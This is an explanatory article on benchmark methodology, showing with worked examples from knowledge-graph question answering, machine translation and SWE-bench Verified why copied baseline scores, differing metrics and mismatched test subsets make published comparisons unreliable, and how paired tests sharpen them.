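# Comparing new benchmark results with published scores: why earlier systems should be re-evaluated on the same samples and metric

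## What a benchmark score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure AI systems. A system can be a model alone or a model with its prompts, tools and surrounding code. Researchers who present a new system usually print its score in a table beside those of earlier or simpler systems, called baselines. Most readers assume that the system with the highest score is the best, which is safe only if all the scores were produced in the same way. Often they were not, partly because authors copy baseline scores from other publications. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found such copying in 22 of 40 technical reports on openly released language models.

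### Two benchmarks about facts

Question answering over a knowledge graph (KGQA) is a good worked example because many of its questions have several right answers and its papers rely heavily on the same two benchmarks. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (*Water for Elephants*, produced by, Erwin Stoff). A KGQA system receives a question in plain English and has to return the entities in the graph that answer it.

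*The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) released WebQuestionsSP, or WebQSP, the older of the two benchmarks. Five annotators tried to translate 5,810 questions from an existing dataset into formal queries over Freebase, a large public knowledge graph whose last version dates from August 2015. They succeeded with 4,737. The answer or set of answers that a query returned from Freebase became the question's gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. The test set has 1,639 questions, and the rest are for training.

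The WebQSP question "What movies have robert pattinson starred in?" has more than one right answer. The other benchmark, Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), contains a harder version, "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" To create such questions, Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, wrote a program that took WebQSP queries and added a condition or a further step to each. Templates turned the new queries into stilted English, which some 200 crowd workers rephrased. *Less but Sufficient* (2026), a KGQA paper, tests on 3,531 of CWQ's 34,689 questions. Even with the added conditions, about 30% of the questions have more than one gold answer.

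A benchmark's gold answers can be wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports that only 52% of 100 WebQSP answers and 49.33% of 300 CWQ answers were judged correct when checked by hand. A system can therefore lose a point for a true answer or gain one by repeating the benchmark's mistake.

### From a question to a score

Take the Pattinson question from WebQSP, and suppose that its gold answer consists of four films: *Twilight*, *Remember Me*, *Water for Elephants* and *Cosmopolis*. (His real list is longer, but four films keep the arithmetic short.) The question with its gold answer is one test item; some papers call it a sample or an example. The code that poses the items, collects the outputs and grades them is the harness. It wraps the question in a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to put one answer on each line, and sends it to the system. The system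 returns three lines:

- Titanic
- Twilight
- Water for Elephants (2011)

The harness now needs an answer-matching rule to determine which lines count as gold answers. If the rule requires identical strings, only *Twilight* counts, because the line for *Water for Elephants* includes "(2011)" and the gold answer doesn't. If a line only has to contain a gold answer, *Water for Elephants* counts too.

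A metric then turns these judgements into a number. The main metric of Yih and colleagues is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of returned answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of gold answers that the system found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With the lenient matching rule, $P = 2/3$ and $R = 2/4$, so the item scores 0.57. With the strict rule, $P = 1/3$ and $R = 1/4$, so it scores 0.29. Another common metric, the hit, is 1 if at least one returned answer is a gold answer, as it is here under either rule. Many papers call this metric "Hits@1", a label with several definitions. Yih and colleagues also report a stricter accuracy that gives credit only when the whole set is right, so the item scores 0 on that metric. The same output can therefore score 0, 0.29, 0.57 or 1, depending on the metric and matching rule.

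The harness repeats this for every item and averages. Written out, a score is a function of five inputs:

$$S(\text{system}, \text{items}, \text{matching}, \text{metric}, \text{run conditions}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{metric}\big(\text{matching}(o_i, A_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $A_i$ is the gold answer to item $i$, and $o_i$ is the system's output for that item under the run conditions. Those conditions are the prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on output length (in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write), the number of runs, and the software and hardware. Some metrics are not plain averages over items, but they depend on the same five inputs.

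The inputs overlap slightly. Many KGQA systems search a small extract of Freebase prepared in advance for each question, which could count as part of the items or the run conditions. Either way, the extract affects the score. In the extracts that *Less but Sufficient* used for CWQ, 683 of the 3,531 test questions (19.3%) have no reachable gold answer, which puts a system confined to those extracts at a disadvantage.

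### What happens when an input moves

In *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, Belz (2021) borrows vocabulary from metrology, the science of measurement, and treats a score as a measured value that depends on the quantity, the object, the time and the conditions. One example is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which was weighed seven times with results from 87.2 to 92 grams. Most of the difference arose in 1991, when conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion.

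A text classifier that grades essays by language learners had a published weighted F1 of 0.726. Four other teams repeated the evaluation, and the eight recorded scores range from 0.680 to 0.732. Even when the teams kept conditions as close to identical as they could, the scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.726. Belz notes that much of the field would consider a gap of that size an impressive improvement. Bestgen, who repeated the evaluation, got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 inside a software container, using the same code and random seed.

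The same metric name can also refer to different calculations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) computed it for Llama-2-7B with two common pieces of software and got 5.47 and 8.79. The model's total error on the text was identical, but one program divides that total by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

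Changing the harness often changes several inputs at once, because each harness has its own prompts, matching rule and defaults. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 from different harnesses on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. That difference of about 15 points is larger than most new models' gains over their predecessors.

In the WebQSP paper, Yih and colleagues report that an earlier version of their system had an F1 of 60.3 on the 1,639 test questions, graded against the old dataset's answers. After they retrained it on the new answers and graded it against them, it scored 66.8. They warn in a footnote that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since many of the old answers were wrong or incomplete. A reader cannot tell how much of the 6.5-point gain came from better training and how much from a better answer key.

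### What a results table leaves out

A typical table names only one of the five inputs, the system, in the left-hand column. The benchmark's name, at the top, stands in for the other four. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) calls this a flat triple of model, benchmark name and score. Even the benchmark's name can be imprecise. In the paper's example, GPT-5 is said to score 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, but the score comes from a run by the firm Artificial Analysis on a set called MATH-500.

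They also found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in public sources lack at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation. The maximum output length is missing from 95.6% of them, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 93.9%. The count covers only minimal requirements and leaves out random seeds and hardware. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation, also lists the effort that went into developing a system and the system's failures on individual items among the things a bare score can hide.

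*RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has a typical KGQA results table, comparing its own system with 18 baselines on WebQSP and CWQ. The Hits@1 scores on WebQSP are nearly equal for PoG (83.13) and EffiQA (82.90), but the authors ran PoG themselves and copied EffiQA's score from its original paper. They disclose in the caption that they copied scores for methods without public code, and they mark eight such baselines in an appendix. Without those notes, the two scores would appear to come from the same test.

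### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Someone who doubts a comparison can repeat all or part of it, but the usual terms for doing so have conflicting definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery says that a different team reproduces a result when it uses the original authors' materials and replicates it when it does not. Belz cites Drummond, who holds that running the same experiment again is mere replication and that true reproduction means reaching the result by other means. "Re-score", "re-run" and "retrain" are clearer because they describe what the person does.

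Re-scoring means grading a system's stored outputs again with a different matching rule or metric, so the system, the questions and the run conditions stay the same. Talmor and Berant did this on a small dataset (not CWQ) after they noticed that their system sometimes gave correct answers that were spelled differently from the gold answers. They corrected those cases by hand, and F1 on the development questions rose from 43.1 to 46.9. Re-scoring takes almost no computing unless the grader is a language model, but somebody must have kept the outputs. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a grouping of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs for every run.

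Re-running an existing system means having it produce new outputs and grading those. The system stays fixed, but the evaluator can set the other four inputs. Re-running can expose faults that re-scoring could not repair. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and found that the official outputs of one model, Pythia, were empty on a reasoning test and had scored zero. In their own run, Pythia produced real answers, most of them wrong, and got a low but nonzero score.

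Re-running a system requires model calls, and the price varies widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that ToG, a KGQA method that explores the graph through about 11 model calls per question, costs $19.35 per 10,000 questions, against $0.21 for MemQ, which makes one call. At that rate, running ToG on the WebQSP test set would cost about three dollars. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running everything in their public collection of results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they call the estimate conservative.

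Retraining means building an earlier method again from its description or code and tuning its settings afresh. This produces a new trained model whose score depends on the skill and patience of whoever built it, so retraining takes labour and judgement as well as computing. One team that repeated the essay classifier experiment got 0.680 with the original code and 0.732 after rewriting it in another programming language, a difference Belz attributes to the rewrite. Yuan and colleagues changed a baseline deliberately. The ChatKBQA paper had used a model with 13 billion parameters on CWQ, and Yuan and colleagues substituted one with 7 billion to compare the methods at the same size. That choice is defensible, but the score in their table is for a smaller version of ChatKBQA than the one in the original paper.

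The International Network advises always grading every system the same way. It says that how far to standardise the way systems produce outputs depends on the purpose, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another and then reveal little about what the second model can do.

CWQ's history shows how much such choices can matter. Talmor and Berant's best system scored 27.5 on the test set in 2018, and Yuan and colleagues reported 89.66 in 2026. KGQA systems have surely improved a great deal since 2018, but the 62-point difference does not measure how much. The 2018 system had to find its answers through a web search engine, and it got credit only if its top answer matched a gold answer as a string. The 2026 system queries Freebase, the database that supplied the gold answers, and gets credit if any answer in the set it returns is right.

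## Copied scores: how common they are and what they assume

In the WebQSP results of Yuan and colleagues, PoG, which they ran themselves, is just ahead of EffiQA, whose score they copied. A reader who concludes that PoG is better has reasoned like this:

1. PoG scored 83.13 under the conditions that Yuan and colleagues set.
2. EffiQA scored 82.90 under the conditions that its own authors set.
3. The two sets of conditions are the same, or differ too little to matter.
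4. Therefore PoG is the better system.

"Conditions" here means all four inputs to a score besides the system. The table has the numbers for steps 1 and 2 but no evidence for step 3.

### What a printed lead is made of

Suppose that the authors of a new system A test it under conditions $c$ and copy the score of a baseline B, which somebody else tested under conditions $c'$. The lead they print is $S(A,c) - S(B,c')$. Adding and subtracting $S(B,c)$, the score that B would get under A's conditions, splits this lead into two parts:

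$$S(A,c) - S(B,c') = \underbrace{[S(A,c) - S(B,c)]}_{\text{real lead}} + \underbrace{[S(B,c) - S(B,c')]}_{\text{shift}}$$

The real lead is the difference between the two systems' scores under the same conditions, while the shift is the difference between B's own scores under two sets of conditions and does not depend on A. A reader cannot separate the two because the table does not include $S(B,c)$. Finding it requires re-running B, or at least re-scoring its outputs, under conditions $c$.

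If the shift is positive, B would score higher under A's conditions than it did in the original publication, so the printed lead overstates A's advantage. If the shift is negative, the printed lead understates it. A is ahead under conditions $c$ exactly when the printed lead is larger than the shift, so "too little to matter" in step 3 means a shift smaller than the printed lead. PoG's lead over EffiQA is 0.23 points, or about four of WebQSP's 1,639 test questions. Five more hits for EffiQA under the conditions of Yuan and colleagues would reverse the order. A 20-point lead would remain even after a shift as large as the 15-point difference between LLaMA 65B's two published MMLU scores.

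### How often authors copy

Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* examines 40 technical reports, a random sample, stratified by year, of the 64 linked from the documentation of transformers, a widely used library of model code. Copied scores appear in 22 of the 40, making up all the comparison scores in four reports and some of them in the other 18. Only eight of the 40 reports give scores from re-running the comparison models under one setup. Four of those eight are among the ten reports from 2025, and two are among the 14 from 2024, which may be a sign of improvement or just chance.

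Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded every report separately and had to back each answer with a quotation and a page number. A script then checked that each quotation occurs in the report, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The first two models gave the same answer about copying for 82% of the reports (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.73). The script does not test whether a model understood the passage it quoted, and no human has checked the coding, so the true figure could easily be a few reports higher or lower than 22. It is more likely to be higher, because in 11 reports the coders found nothing that settled whether scores had been copied. The sample also leaves out the most poorly documented designs, since 80 of the library's 171 language-model designs have no linked paper.

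Türkoğlu proposes seven reporting rules. The third asks authors to re-run comparison models under one setup and to say which scores they copied. Identifying the copied scores takes only a few words. This rule and four others match items that the coders measured. The four ask authors to test the model with and without each new component, report more than one run or say that there was only one, open the model to outside evaluators, and disclose the training data, token count and computing used. The remaining two, which the coders did not measure, ask authors to separate new parts from borrowed ones and to describe how their code differs from that of the closest public model. Of the 40 reports, 24 met none of the five measured items. The reports on Mistral 7B and OLMoE, two openly released models, followed the rule on re-running. Mistral 7B reports that every comparison model was run through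 its developers' own evaluation pipeline.

Such a count depends on what authors disclose. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found undisclosed copying by comparing the printed numbers. SMOTE is a 2002 technique for training classifiers on data in which one class is rare. It creates artificial examples of that class by interpolating between real ones. Researchers have since published many variants, which they usually test against plain SMOTE and each other.

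The paper on one variant, QC-SMOTE, copied its baseline numbers from the paper on another, VS-SMOTE. The SMOTE column in the paper on a related method, MC-CCR, matches the one in the MC-RBO paper to two decimals on all 20 datasets. The same research group wrote both papers and used the same setup, so the shift there should be close to zero. The third case is harder to excuse. Six columns in the EMDO paper repeat the results in another group's paper on AMDO, value for value, on all nine datasets the two papers share. The EMDO paper says that it used the same datasets as the AMDO paper but not that it copied the results, so a reader would assume that the baselines had been run again.

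Intharah and colleagues also found that a shared dataset name is weak evidence for step 3. Of 192 datasets whose size appears in at least two papers, 90 appear with more than one size. The dataset "thyroid", for example, has 7,200 records in five papers and 720 in four. Copying tables can also spread mistakes. The papers on MC-CCR and MC-RBO both give a class ratio of 1.17 for a dataset called "vehicle", a value that no definition of the ratio produces from the dataset's class counts. AI agents did much of the extraction for this review too, but here the authors checked samples of it. In a blind second pass, 84.2% of 1,706 extracted values matched those from the first.

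### Machine translation, where researchers measured the shift

Machine translation has the longest record of copied scores. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compare at least two translation systems. Copying was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 contained comparisons with copied scores. This figure is a lower bound because Marie and colleagues counted a paper only when they found evidence of copying.

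Nearly all of these papers (98.8%) use the metric BLEU. It measures how many short word sequences in the system's translation, usually of up to four words, also occur in a human reference translation. To compute it, a program first splits both texts into tokens, here words and punctuation marks. There are many ways to do this. For instance, if the program splits "rich-text" in the reference into two words, a translation that has only "text" there can match one of them.

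To see how much such choices matter, Marie and colleagues took finished translations by two systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. They left the translations as they were and changed only how they processed the text before scoring:

| Processing of translation and reference | Tohoku-AIP-NTT, Japanese to English | Volctrans, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the scoring tool's own | 25.5 | 36.6 |
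| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation standardised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Split into tokens beforehand | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Split, punctuation standardised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| Split more aggressively, punctuation standardised | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The most aggressive processing raises Tohoku's Japanese–English score by 2.3 points, although the translation is unchanged. In the competition's BLEU ranking, NiuTrans led that language pair with 26.6, 1.1 points ahead of Tohoku. If Tohoku had reported its higher score and copied NiuTrans's 26.6 from the ranking, it would have shown a lead of 1.2 points for a system that was 1.1 points behind.

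In this example the conditions changed for the new system, so it is easier to measure the shift on A than on B:

$$S(A,c) - S(B,c') = [S(A,c) - S(A,c')] + [S(A,c') - S(B,c')] = 2.3 + (-1.1) = 1.2$$

This version of the split has a practical use. Authors always have their own system's outputs, so if they know exactly how somebody scored the baseline, they can score their own system the same way and print a fair comparison without running the baseline at all. (Human judges at the competition preferred Tohoku's translations to NiuTrans's. The faulty table would have had the right order by accident.)

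Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, had already measured the same effect with common configurations. One system's German–English translations scored from 31.2 to 33.0, and the range averaged about one point across 12 language directions. The number of reference translations matters even more. For English to Finnish, the same system scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two.

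Post then tried to work out which configuration each of seven influential papers had used. He found no clear answer for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One team had split compound words before scoring but mentioned it only on the project's website. Even a careful researcher can make scoring mistakes. An early version of Post's own software accidentally altered the reference translations, which changed scores by half a point.

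Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations itself instead of leaving them to the user. The user supplies plain translated text. SacreBLEU splits both texts by the rules that WMT uses and prints the score with a signature, a short string that records the test set, language pair, treatment of capital letters, number of references, smoothing method, tokenizer and program version. If two scores have the same signature, the scoring cannot account for the difference between them.

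The idea came from research on parsing, the analysis of sentences into grammatical parts. Parsing researchers agreed on one scoring program, evalb, and one settings file for awkward cases such as punctuation. According to Post, this let them compare scores safely across papers for almost thirty years.

Marie and colleagues found that SacreBLEU was still far from widespread among translation researchers in 2020, even among those who copied scores. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) reviewed 14 papers on that topic. Ten gave too little detail about how BLEU was computed, and authors tended to copy earlier scores without knowing whether the procedures matched.

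A later count, reported by Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, is somewhat better. Of 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023, 183 referred to SacreBLEU, a little over half, while 122 left it unclear how BLEU was computed.

The same problem has reappeared in COMET, a newer metric. COMET is a language model trained to predict how human judges would rate a translation. It agrees with them much better than BLEU does, but its scores depend on the installed software. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored one system's translations with two versions of the COMET package. From English to German, the older package gave 0.796 and the newer one 0.837. From English to Chinese, the older gave 0.911 and the newer 0.862. Users with an outdated version of Python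 get the older package automatically, without warning.

Copying scores from the older package into a table of new ones would therefore make the baseline look too weak in German and too strong in Chinese. Zouhar and colleagues released a signature tool for COMET, sacreCOMET, modelled on Post's.

### When copying is defensible

The simplest argument for copying scores is that it saves time and money. *AgentExpt* (2025) describes a database that connects 108,825 AI papers with 116,970 baseline methods through 543,205 links, one for each use of a baseline in a paper. An average paper therefore has five baselines, and an average baseline appears in four or five papers. The links don't record where the scores came from. If all these papers' authors ran all their baselines, they would do more than half a million evaluations, when about 117,000 would be enough to give each baseline one score. But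 because baselines are reused so often, one wrong score can end up in several papers. Sometimes authors have to copy a score because they cannot run the other system.

Another argument for copying is that it is fairer to the baseline. B's developers know how to run it and want it to do well, whereas a rival team may pick a poor prompt or the wrong settings and has little reason to notice. In that case $S(B,c)$ is lower than $S(B,c')$, so the shift is negative and a lead over the copied score, if anything, understates the new system's advantage.

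Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found good evidence of this in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a language model for its answers and is supposed to improve its reasoning. Most of the papers reported scores for the model before this training that were well below the official scores from the developers of Qwen, the model family used, or below those from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the model did worse after the training than a correct evaluation showed it could do before. If the papers had copied the official scores, some of the gains they reported would have disappeared.

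These authors had tested the model themselves before and after training, which is supposed to be the safe method. But the same test conditions can lower one system's score without affecting the other's. Chandak and colleagues suspect causes such as a low limit on output length or a prompt that led the untrained model to answer in the wrong format. A model can learn the format during training without getting any better at reasoning. The official scores are an imperfect baseline too, because some come from prompts with worked examples, and Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing those with scores from prompts without examples is not fully fair.

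The argument from fairness has limits, though, because the original authors' careful tuning doesn't help if a later team grades more generously. In the translation example, a team that scored its system with the official tool got 25.5, but a later team with aggressive text processing would have given the same translations 27.8, so the shift is positive. The same happens with CWQ, where answers were graded more loosely in 2026 than in 2018.

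It also matters who ran the baselines. QC-SMOTE took its baseline scores from the VS-SMOTE paper, which was promoting a competing method of its own. Neither research team had an incentive to get the best possible results from the baselines.

If a copied score is probably too high, a new system that beats it is probably better. But if the new system falls short of it, the comparison doesn't show which is better, because the baseline might also have done worse under the new conditions. Each copied score in a table can also be too high or too low by a different amount, so the ranking of the baselines against each other means little.

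Another partial defence is that a common scoring program, or a central server that grades everyone's submissions, makes the shift zero for the inputs it controls. A SacreBLEU signature records the test items, the metric and the matching, but not how anyone ran the translation system. SacreBLEU also helps only if authors use it properly. Marie and colleagues found several who compared its scores with scores from other programs, and many who left out the signature.

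WMT works almost like a central server, because all entrants translate the same texts and the organisers collect the results. But if a server's operators update the grading software without rescoring old entries, the leaderboard will mix incompatible scores, much like a table that combines scores from two COMET packages.

Scoring systems the same way does not remove the effect of differences in their training data, and how much those differences matter depends on the claim. Marie and colleagues trained the same English–German translation model several times, changing only the maximum sentence length in the training data. BLEU was 30.9 with a limit of 120 tokens and 26.6 with a limit of 60. The reason for such a difference doesn't matter to a customer who wants the best finished translator, but a researcher can't attribute it to a new training method when the data may have been responsible.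 Marie and colleagues estimate that 38.5% of papers from 2019 and 2020 compared systems that had not used exactly the same data.

Copied scores also prevent statistical testing of the difference between two systems, even when they come with a signature, because the test needs both sets of outputs and a copied score comes without them. To show how a score gap alone can mislead, Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of Tohoku's Japanese–English output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU dropped from 25.5 to 18.7 because the metric penalised the increase in length. A standard significance test found no significant difference between the two outputs, which were identical except for that sentence, although most readers would take a 6.8-point gap as proof that one system is far better.

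Marie and colleagues conclude that authors should not compare copied scores. If they cannot avoid it, they should use only scores that a tool such as SacreBLEU makes comparable, and give all the details needed to reproduce them. Türkoğlu is more lenient and accepts copied scores as a last resort if authors mark them. Readers then know that there may be a shift, but not its direction or size. That is enough when a system leads by 20 points but not when it leads by one BLEU point, because Post found that changing the configuration alone often moves scores by that much, which is more than many of the gains that authors report for new methods.

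## The same samples: subsets, versions and paired comparison

Two scores are computed on the same samples when they cover the same test items, in the same version, with the same gold answers. A shared benchmark name does not guarantee any of this. In KGQA, all three conditions fail regularly, even though WebQSP and CWQ are fixed sets that anyone can download.

### One name, several test sets

WebQSP has 1,639 test questions, and *TRACE* (2026), a KGQA paper, uses all of them. *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) and *UniRel* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) use 1,628. *Enrich-on-Graph* explains that, for fairness, it prepares the data in the same way as an earlier system, RoG. Its scores are therefore comparable with those of other papers that follow RoG, but less so with the rest.

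Tang and colleagues compare their own scores with copied ones. In one row of their WebQSP results, their system leads by 70.50 to 70.49, and they print the higher number in bold. One question out of 1,628 is worth 0.06 points, so the 0.01-point lead is about a sixth of a question.

Readers can sometimes detect a mismatch from the printed scores alone. Each question is either a hit or a miss, so the share of hits must be a whole number divided by the number of questions. One version of Yuan and colleagues' system scores 90.73 on WebQSP, which is 1,487 hits out of 1,639. Their re-run of RoG scores 86.18, which no whole number of hits out of 1,639 gives, but 1,403 out of 1,628 does. They used RoG's official code, which may have loaded RoG's own, shorter test set. About one in six percentages with two decimals would fit 1,628 by chance, so the match is only a hint. PoG's 83.13 fits neither 1,639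 nor 1,628. It could be an average over several runs, or PoG may have answered a different number of questions.

CWQ has 3,531 test questions, but *OpCredit* (2026) does not score those that lack a gold answer or a topic entity (the entity where the graph search starts). This is sensible, since no system can get a question right if it has no gold answer, but a paper that keeps such questions will have lower scores because it counts each one as a failure.

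Ning, Xu and colleagues (2025) depart further in *Privacy-protected Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, which studies systems that must hide entity names from the language model. They tested on 1,000 of the CWQ questions and also changed the gold answers. According to them, the original data gives only one answer per question, so they ran the benchmark's own queries on Freebase and accepted every entity returned. They warn that their CWQ scores therefore differ from those reported for ToG, GoG and PoG. Yet *Enrich-on-Graph* counts two or more gold answers for 29.4% of CWQ questions, so at least two versions of the answers seem to be in use.

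Suppose *Twilight* was the only gold answer to the Pattinson question, and the other three films were added later. A system that answers *Remember Me* now gets a hit. For a fixed set of outputs, adding gold answers can raise the share of hits but not lower it. F1 can rise or fall. The score of a system that returns only *Twilight* drops from 1 to 0.4, because it has now found one answer out of four.

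Ning and colleagues ran all their baselines on the same 1,000 questions with the same answers, so the samples match within their table. A score copied from it into another table may not be comparable with the scores there. Ning and colleagues report 49.8 for PoG on CWQ, while Yuan and colleagues report 64.67, and both teams used GPT-4o-mini. Most of that gap probably comes from the hidden entity names, but readers couldn't tell that from a table that listed either score under "CWQ".

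They also report scores on a second test set, which excludes every question that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the graph and keeps 535 of the 1,639 WebQSP questions. ToG's score fell from 64.9 on the full set to 8.2 on the filtered one, while TrustUQA, which turns questions into formal queries, went from 47.4 to 48.4. ToG therefore went from leading by 17.5 points to trailing by 40.2. The filter suits their purpose of testing whether a system can use private facts that the model never learned, but it also shows how far a ranking can move when questions are chosen according to whether a particular model can already answer them.

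### How much the missing items can matter

Suppose that a benchmark has $n$ items, a team leaves out $k$ of them, and its system scores $s$ on the rest. The system could have failed all the missing items or got full marks on all of them, so its score $S$ on the whole benchmark satisfies

$$\frac{(n-k)\,s}{n} \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{(n-k)\,s + k}{n}$$

This range is $k/n$ wide and contains $s$, so the full score cannot differ from the published one by more than $k/n$. The bound holds for any metric that averages item scores between 0 and 1, including F1. With 11 of 1,639 questions missing, the bound is 0.67 points, almost three times PoG's lead over EffiQA. For a strong system, most of the range lies below $s$. A system that scores 90% on the 1,628 questions could score up to 0.60 points lower on the full set, but at most 0.07 points higher.

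For 1,000 CWQ questions out of 3,531 the bound is 72 points, which is useless. If the 1,000 are a random draw, though, statistics gives a much narrower range. For a system that gets 70% of them right, the 95% interval extends this far on either side:

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}}\;\sqrt{\frac{3531-1000}{3531-1}} \approx 0.024$$

The first square root is the usual standard error of a percentage. The second narrows the interval because the 1,000 questions are 28% of the full 3,531. The result is about 2.4 points either way. If two teams each drew their own random 1,000, they could easily score the same system 3 points apart. They can avoid this with no extra work by agreeing on one list of questions.

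The random draw is essential because questions that drop out when a program crashes or a search finds no answer may well be harder or easier than the rest. In that case, only the bound is reliable.

### SWE-bench Verified on fewer than 500 tasks

AI companies leave out items too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests, which serve as the gold answer.

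In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported a score of 54.6% for GPT‑4.1. The score leaves out 23 tasks, which the announcement lists by name, because their solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI says the score would be 52.1% if the model had failed all 23. If it had solved them all, the score would be 56.7%. A rival that scored 55% on all 500 tasks could therefore be better or worse than GPT‑4.1.

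GPT‑4.1 still beats o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, on the full benchmark, whatever happened on the missing tasks. In the same table, o3-mini scores 49.3% with the same tasks omitted. If it had solved all 23 and GPT‑4.1 none, the scores would be 51.6% and 52.1%. In general, when $k$ of $n$ items are missing, a lead on the shared items holds on the full benchmark if it exceeds $k/(n-k)$, which is 4.8 points here.

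The research organisation Epoch AI runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on 484 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also notes that GPT-5's developers used 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489, while later Anthropic models were evaluated on all 500. One of Epoch's 484 tasks has an amended list of tests, so even a task that everyone uses can exist in two versions.

For Epoch's 16 missing tasks, the bound is 3.2 points, but the actual effect seems much smaller. GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9% on the benchmark's official leaderboard for systems with minimal tools, and it would score 59.8% without those tasks. Systems on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most of the excluded tasks can be solved. The bound is a worst case, and readers who treat it as a typical error will dismiss too many comparisons.

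Near the top of the ranking, however, a few tasks can change the order. The evaluation firm Vals AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that the three best systems scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% as of 1 September 2026. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the first system is three tasks ahead of the second and four ahead of the third. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are too close to the ceiling.

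Two systems can be evaluated on the same samples even though the samples are flawed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. The leader in Vals AI's ranking failed only 15 tasks in the benchmark. Unless somebody has repaired the tests since, it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks, which is easier for a model trained on the published solutions. OpenAI's second complaint is that models learned from those solutions in training. If one model was trained on more of them than another, the comparison is unfair even when both are evaluated on the same tasks.

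### Why shared items sharpen a comparison

Using the same items has a second benefit, which is statistical. Suppose that systems A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and A gets 720 right and B 700. Item by item, the results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 660 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 240 |

Whether A's 2-point lead is more than luck depends on how much it would vary across other sets of 1,000 questions of the same kind.

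Somebody who knows only the two totals has to treat them as results from separate tests. The variances of the two scores then add up, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1000} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

If the standard error of the difference between two scores is 2.0 points, a 2-point lead is indistinguishable from noise, because the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −2 to +6 points.

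But the two systems took the same test, so a batch of hard questions would have lowered both scores and left the lead much as it was. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the difference on each item. That difference is +1 on 60 items, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 900, so the standard error of its average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(60+40)/1000 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.010$$

The standard error is now 1.0 point, and the interval runs from just above 0 to about 4. A's lead is now borderline significant, although no questions were added. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,000 questions per system to be equally precise.

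McNemar's test uses the same idea. The 900 questions on which the systems agree say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. If A and B were equally good, each of the remaining 100 questions would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ items won only by A and $c$ won only by B, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{100} = 4$$

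The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so A's advantage is narrowly significant ($p = 0.046$). The exact probability that 100 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 is $p = 0.057$, which narrowly misses significance. A sensible author would call this weak evidence for A, whichever side of 5% the p-value falls on.

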